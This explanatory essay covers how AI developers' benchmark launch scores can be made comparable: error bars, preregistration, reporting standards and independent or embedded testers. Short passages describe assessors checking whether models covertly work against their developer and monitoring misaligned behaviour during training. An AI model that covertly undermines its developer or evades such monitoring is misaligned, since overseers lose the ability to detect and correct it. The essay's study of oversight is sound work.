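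This rule is easy to evade because effort is hard to measure. A developer's engineers know from months of work how their own model responds, so trying ten prompts on each model may help theirs more than a rival's. They could also search only among prompts in a format that suits their own model. Inviting rivals to supply their own settings would reduce the problem, but the rivals would have to cooperate shortly before a competitor's launch.

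### Ranges and curves instead of single numbers

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single prompt by reporting the average and range of results over several. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports this with over 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. The agents often handled failed requests and malformed data well, but could fail when an instruction was reworded without a change in meaning. The researchers ran each task five times. They want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement and to recommend varying prompts systematically.

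Testing five prompts five times each takes 25 runs. Using a different prompt in each of five runs also averages over prompts and takes only five, but it can't separate the variation due to prompts from the variation due to chance. Whoever picks the prompts can still favour a model, for example by choosing five paraphrases that share a layout that suits it. Averaging over careless prompts also understates how well a model can do with good ones. Rewording seems to change current reasoning models' scores on multiple-choice tests by a few points at most, so using several prompts is probably most useful for small models, embedding models and AI graders.

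A curve can show how scores vary with budget, as a range does for other choices. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed in June 2026 that developers plot scores against tokens or cost. With a curve, nobody has to choose a single token limit or effort level. On the accounting benchmark, for example, a higher spending limit put Claude Fable 5 ahead of Muse Spark 1.1. Readers with both models' curves could see roughly where they cross and compare the models at a budget they can afford.

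Each extra point on a curve normally requires another run of the benchmark. Evaluators can save money by making one long run and counting how many tasks the agent had finished at each token limit. This is accurate only if the agent would behave the same way under every limit, and an agent that is shown its remaining budget may commit to an answer sooner when little is left. Developers can choose whichever unit, tokens or dollars, makes their model look better, or end the axis just before a rival model overtakes it. If they publish both token counts and prices, readers can redraw the curve in either unit and update it when prices change.

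### Labels for harnesses and versions

ARC Prize publishes one result under a common harness and another under the developer's, and this could become a general rule. The developer then can't choose between the two harnesses after seeing the scores. This requires a second set of runs. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the two runs together cost about $43,000.

Labels easily get lost when someone copies a score. OpenAI's launch table put both kinds of result in one row, and ARC Prize's own results list leaves the label out. Including the harness in the benchmark's name would help, because a table would then have separate rows for "ARC-AGI-3, Standard" and "ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter", with a blank wherever a model has no score. Somebody also has to justify the choice of common harness.

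Benchmarks also need version labels. The International Network recommends a numbering scheme from software development, as in v1.0.0. The first number changes after a significant redesign, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. Scores from versions with different first numbers don't belong in the same row. But a bug fix can also change a score drastically, as it did in Li and colleagues' study of alignment benchmarks, even though it might change only the third number. The model, the harness and the evaluation package each need a version label too.

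When a developer revises a published score, a change note should give the date, the old score, the new score and the reason. Writing one takes little effort, and with one, readers of OpenAI's Astra announcement would not have had to compare archived copies. Even under this rule, a developer can replace a score before publication without telling anyone.

### Committing to a plan before the run

Preregistration means fixing the aims and methods of a study before collecting data. For AI tests, the International Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with a draft of the report, before model setup begins. A useful plan lists the benchmarks, rival models, configuration, number of runs and main score, and states how to treat refusals and failed runs.

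A public plan lets readers detect selective reporting by comparing the plan with the launch table and looking for missing rows. It also limits the unintentional bias that arises when engineers look for faults only after a disappointing score. If the grading program rejects correct answers, the team can still fix it, but should regrade every model and report the scores from before and after the fix.

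Committing to a test plan in advance reduces flexibility. The model and the harness often keep changing until the last days before a launch, so a plan written a month earlier may describe a test that no longer makes sense. A developer may also not want rivals to learn which benchmarks it cares about. In that case, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but once the developer releases the plan, readers can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

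A dishonest developer could run the tests first and write the plan around the results, or register several plans and reveal only one. A public register would expose the unused plans. Preventing secret early runs is harder and requires new questions or questions held by someone else.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

Even when two models run under identical, fully disclosed settings, the lead of one over the other may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, its standard error is

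√(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose model A solves 80 percent of 500 tasks and model B solves 78 percent. The formula gives standard errors of 1.79 and 1.85 points. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.85²), or about 2.6 points. A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95 percent level, so A would need a lead of about 5 points.

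But A and B attempted the same tasks, and a task that defeats one model will often defeat the other. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by comparing the two models task by task. Suppose the outcomes are:

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 375 | 25 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 |

The difference is 0 on the 460 tasks where both models succeed or both fail, +1 on 25 tasks and −1 on 15. The average difference is 10/500, or 0.02, and its standard error is

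√(((25 + 15) / 500 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points. This is half the unpaired figure, but the 95 percent confidence interval still runs from −0.5 to +4.5 points. It includes zero, so the lead isn't significant.

If the models still differed on 40 tasks, A would have to win 27 of them instead of 25 for its lead to be significant. On a larger benchmark with the same proportions, an observed 2-point lead becomes significant at about 765 tasks. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 2-point lead needs about 1,560 tasks, more than most agent benchmarks have.

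Paired analysis requires results for each task, which launch tables omit. Miller suggests publishing the difference between the two models, its standard error and the correlation between their results. If the individual standard errors are SE_A and SE_B and the correlation is ρ, the paired standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B).

In the example, ρ is about 0.76. A developer could publish this number without revealing any of the questions.

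Some benchmarks contain groups of related questions, which provide less information than the same number of separate ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong at once. To correct for this, Miller adds a term to the squared standard error:

(1 / n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In results from Anthropic's models, this correction tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages. In a coding benchmark, bugs from the same software project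 could form such groups.

Asking each question several times also reduces the error, but only up to a point. Miller calculates that if a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. Repeats help more in a paired comparison, where differences in question difficulty partly cancel out.

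Setting the temperature to 0 also makes answers less random, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose because it can change the score. On true-or-false questions, it has the same effect as taking a majority vote over a very large number of answers. If the model's chance of being right varies evenly from one-third to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to 0 raises its average score from 67 to 75 percent.

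NIST's 2026 report AI 800-3 uses generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 leading models and three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, it relies on more assumptions, and a developer who can choose among statistical methods after seeing the results gains another free choice.

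None of these error margins accounts for a search through configurations, because the formulas assume that the evaluator fixed the settings in advance. Each margin also applies to only one comparison. If a developer's launch table compares its model with an equally good one on 20 independent benchmarks, the developer's model has a 40 percent chance of a statistically significant lead on at least one.

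### Four written standards

On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, so the Princeton researchers asked for a firmer rule.

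The comment period ended on 31 March, but a list of updates from NIST in early December showed no final version. CAISI, the centre that wrote the draft, has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The International Network has already built its own guidance on the draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that guidance as the network's first. It covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents.

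Every Eval Ever, the repository behind the audit of public scores, is also a standard file format for results. Each record has four blocks of information: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. A record with blank fields is still valid, but the gaps are visible. According to an IBM Research article, nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and conflicting results remain side by side. The repository held about 230,000 results at the time of the article. Sharing results also saves money, since reproducing these could cost up to $370,000, even without the expensive tests of agents and reasoning models.

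Evaluation Cards present these records to readers. Reuel and colleagues based the format on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Each score has a path of up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the subset and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's claimed 99.4 percent "on MATH" is a score reported by Artificial Analysis for the advanced questions in MATH-500. The cards also show who reported each score and flag missing settings, incomplete documentation and differences between sources.

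Software fills in the cards from existing sources because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand, so the cards can contain only published information. The median benchmark had content in only 10.7 percent of the documentation fields. Reuel and colleagues also left the recording of commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes 27 questions, some mandatory, for describing a benchmark. They cover who created it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. The researchers, who work at Meta, tried the form on established benchmarks, including the programming test HumanEval. Readers can learn from a factsheet how the grading works and whether the benchmark's questions may have leaked into training data. But two developers could cite the same factsheet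 and still use different token limits when they run the benchmark.

| Standard | What it describes | What it requires | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Good practice from planning to reporting | Nothing, since it is voluntary | Intended for technical staff at developers, customers and outside evaluators |
| Every Eval Ever | A single result and its settings | A common file format, with blanks allowed | Volunteer contributors, and the Evaluation Cards project |
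| Evaluation Cards | Published results for a model or benchmark | No form to fill in | Intended for researchers and policy readers |
| Eval Factsheets | The design of a benchmark | Answers to the mandatory questions | Intended for benchmark creators |

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, has a narrower scope but covers elicitation and how developers interpret the results in more detail. Even a complete Every Eval Ever record can leave out unpublished runs, so these formats work best with a published count of tries or a registered plan.

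### Checking a launch table

A reader can apply these rules to any launch table, even one with few footnotes:

1. Compare the number of attempts, tools, harness, effort level and budget across each row. If they differ or are missing, don't treat the row as a ranking.
2. Find out who tested the rival models, and whether those models had their best available settings.
3. Check that every score uses the same version of the benchmark, the same tasks and the same scoring rule.
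4. Convert the lead into tasks. A 2-point lead on a 100-task benchmark is two tasks.
5. Calculate the standard error of one score with √(p(1 − p) / n). Without paired results, treat a lead of less than about 2.8 times that number as a possible tie.
6. Look up what the tested setting costs and whether customers can buy it.
7. Compare the list of benchmarks with the developer's previous launch, and look for independent scores on any that have disappeared.
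8. If a low score is the flattering one, look for evidence that the testers tried hard to get a high one.

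## Who should run the comparison

A developer can promise to count its tries, tune rival models with equal effort and follow a registered plan, but outsiders can't check these promises if the developer runs the tests and keeps the records. Self-testing does have advantages, because the developer's engineers know how to get good results from their own model, can test it before launch, and don't have to share trade secrets.

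The smallest change would be for developers to agree on one method for each public benchmark and publish a joint report of results for current and retired models. This would end the differences in subsets and tools that made their SWE-bench Verified scores hard to compare. Developers would still run the tests themselves, so they could still hide runs, and each would negotiate the method knowing which settings suit its own model. Rivals can cooperate on testing, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying it compared notes because designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

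Independent testers can avoid the conflict of interest by testing a model after its release, as ordinary customers. Epoch AI, for example, uses documented settings for every model and funds its benchmarking mainly through grants and donations. For most of the benchmarks it runs, readers can open a log of each exchange with the model and see how the answer was scored. But the press has usually reported the developer's own numbers before an independent result appears.

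### A proposal for testing before launch

The person who wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws of SWE-bench Verified proposed in 2026 that outside testers should produce the scores published at a model's launch. At least a week before release, the developer would give a tester access to the model and list the benchmarks it wanted run. The tester would run them with a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the developer preferred its own harness, the tester would run the benchmarks with that as well and report both scores.

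Several nonprofit testers could each specialise in an area such as coding or biosecurity. Companies, governments and donors would fund them, but no tester would depend on a single funder and no AI company would hold a board seat. Developers could also give their internal benchmarks to the testers, who would run them on rival models and keep the questions private.

This plan would remove much of what a developer gains by searching for a configuration that raises its model's score. A fresh run by the tester would, on average, remove the part of the gain that came from luck. The part that came from a setting suited to the model could remain only in the score from the developer's own harness.

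The plan is weaker against selective reporting. Because the developer lists the benchmarks, it could run them all privately first and list only those on which it expects to win. A fixed list for each kind of model would prevent this. A developer could also try several versions of its model and submit the best, though this is harmless if customers receive that version.

A week is also short. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and expected that more elicitation would raise the model's scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Running a finished harness takes much less skilled work than building a good one, so a week is more realistic for producing benchmark scores than for searching for dangerous abilities.

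### Crash tests and company accounts

The proposal cites two precedents, car safety ratings and financial auditing. Euro NCAP has published independent crash ratings since 1997. Manufacturers at first attacked the tests as so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, and manufacturers cooperate because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times and warns that ratings from different periods aren't comparable.

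Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's help, so a manufacturer that refuses to cooperate may still have its car rated. This makes Euro NCAP a better precedent for testing AI models after release than for testing them a week before. Crash tests also use the same barrier and speed for comparable cars, and manufacturers can't object that their cars were designed for a different barrier. AI developers do raise that objection about harnesses, often with good reason, which is why the proposal calls for two scores.

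After the Great Depression exposed misleading company accounts, the United States required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited, and common accounting rules followed. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and this arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron. In 2002, Congress created a board to oversee auditors. This history suggests that testers paid by the companies they test can be useful, but only if they follow shared rules and someone supervises them. AI testing has voluntary guidance but no such supervisor.

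The proposal also relies on reputation. Once one developer submits to outside testing, readers should be suspicious of rivals that refuse. This is the unravelling argument again, and an independent tester would supply the verification it needs. But it works only if readers are suspicious enough of silence, and many participants in the experiment by Jin and colleagues weren't.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

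In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further in one respect and arranged for outside assessors to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors:

| Company | Assessor | Subject | Staff or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
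| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and safeguards | Six staff |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Not stated |
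| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of internal alignment tests | Six weeks |

METR's team at Anthropic has about the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. The team normally can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may state publicly how much access it actually had. Anthropic's other evaluators work under narrower terms, and those at the lowest of its three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

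Redactions can remove much of what readers need to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered.

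OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

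Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has similar rights to explain its limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI remove confidential evidence but not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

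None of the announced assessments covers the capability scores in launch tables. The assessors are looking for serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of these risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, so testing only the final version would miss them. A buyer comparing two products, however, needs scores for the final version.

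Embedded assessors with access to a developer's logs could count the unpublished runs behind a score, which outside testers can't do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. They could test a claim such as "our model leads at equal effort" in the same way, but the developer would have to expand its agreement with the assessors to cover such claims.

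Assessors may also be reluctant to compare companies. Early in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Each company could also withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, whereas a tester that ranks companies must be able to publish results that disappoint some of them.

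An older arrangement for pre-release testing is more relevant to launch scores. Before GPT-5's release, outside organisations ran capability tests on early versions, including METR's time-horizon test and SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the contracts, which required testers to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval and treated results from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, but these terms would also have allowed it to block an embarrassing score, which the 2026 proposal would not allow.

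### Government testers

American and British government bodies also test models, mostly for security risks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes their continuing tests of the company's defences against misuse. Governments are suited to this work because they have unusual expertise in hacking and intelligence analysis. Readers may learn of such tests through the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it reports outside testers' findings, including those of the two government institutes, in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

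Governments can also compare ordinary capabilities. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified on Chinese and American models, and for its study of token budgets, AISI tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in a single harness. Neither was a routine check of the score tables that developers publish at launch. A government tester doesn't need a developer's money, but it may have other interests. The American government competes with China in AI, so CAISI has a stake in how a Chinese model ranks, even if it chooses the benchmarks in advance.

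### Who pays the testers

Under Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator owns no shares in the company it evaluates and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's own arrangements show how hard this is. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't yet exist. Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR also receives model access and tokens from companies.

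Benchmark creators have the same difficulty. ARC Prize accepted donations from five AI laboratories to develop ARC-AGI-3. It promises that donations don't influence its testing, requires donors to accept its standard policy, and has recruited academics to audit the process. These safeguards protect the scoring better than the design. The donations help pay for the games and the software that runs them, and the choice of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. There is no evidence that donors influenced that choice, and ARC Prize published both scores.

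FrontierMath raised a more serious concern because OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, while its rivals had no such access. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's results. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing the problems without training on them, for example by learning which tools help solve them, so withholding the problems from all developers is a better safeguard than an agreement not to train on them.

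Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and close social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these staff.

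METR's published work is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because it shows that an assessor with ties to a company can criticise that company in public. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. But outsiders can't tell what an assessor chose to leave out, and METR admits that in its four-company report it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

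### Private questions, cost and mistakes

Unpublished questions protect a benchmark from contamination, but a tester normally has to send them to the developer's servers. If the developer stores the questions, its engineers may see them or they may enter training data. Concerns like this made data retention an obstacle to testing Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI in 2026, although the foundation's November list includes the later Fable 5.2. A contract can solve much of the problem. For example, OpenAI has offered some safety testers "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't keep their requests. The tester still has to trust the company to comply, so it also helps to replace some questions regularly.

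Secrecy also makes it harder to check the tester's work. Epoch AI requires visitors to prove they are human before reading its logs, and for FrontierMath it shows only the model's work on ten public questions. An independent panel with access to everything, like the one at ARC Prize, can partly replace public inspection.

Testing every launch would be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated the cost of running one model on one web-browsing benchmark at about $20,000. At that price, testing a model on a launch table of 20 benchmarks, each in two harnesses, would cost $800,000, and adding three rival models would raise the total to $3.2 million. For comparison, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. But most benchmarks cost less, developers already pay for much of this testing, and a permanent tester could reuse the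 rivals' scores as long as the benchmark, harness and models hadn't changed.

The harness makes agents particularly expensive to assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests with only one harness to save money may therefore misrank the models for people who use the complete product.

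Outside testers make mistakes, and an official tester's mistake would affect every launch table. Uniform settings don't prevent such mistakes. For instance, Epoch AI's documentation lists the Chat Completions interface for OpenAI's models, although OpenAI has reported slightly better results with its newer interface. A developer should see the logs of its model's runs before publication and be able to publish an objection, but not block the score. Using two testers for important benchmarks would also help, because a fault in one tester's software would show up as a difference between their scores.

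### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A developer that submits a model a week before launch may still be changing it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside assessors both early versions and the final launch candidates of o3. The public version can also differ from the tested one in its safeguards, effort settings or hosting. Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which makes a false claim riskier but doesn't give Arena a way to detect one.

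A tester can check for a swap by repeating part of the benchmark on the public model. Suppose it re-runs 200 tasks and chance alone changes the outcome of 13 percent of them, as it did on the hardest coding tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. The standard error of the difference is √(0.13 / 200), or about 2.5 points, so a drop would have to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant. The check would expose a swap that greatly changed performance, but it could miss a cheaper version that scored 2 points lower. Repeating it a few months later would also show whether the service had deteriorated.

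### What could make developers take part

Existing commitments are mostly voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they negotiate the terms themselves. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help embedded evaluators secure funding, access and independence.

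The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. The report must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

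These requirements would provide much of the information missing from launch tables, but they apply only to evaluations of serious risks, so they don't cover a coding score used only for marketing. The full report goes to the regulator rather than to customers, and the code requires a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

Large customers could act without a new law. A government department or a bank could refuse to sign a major contract until an independent tester had run the model under a stated harness and budget. Many large buyers already run their own tests, so sharing a tester could save them money. They could also ask for the model to be tested at the setting they would buy, so that a developer couldn't win the contract with a score from an effort level that isn't available to them. This would work best for business software, where a few contracts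 are worth a great deal. Individual subscribers lack this bargaining power and would benefit only if the large buyers insisted on publishing the results.
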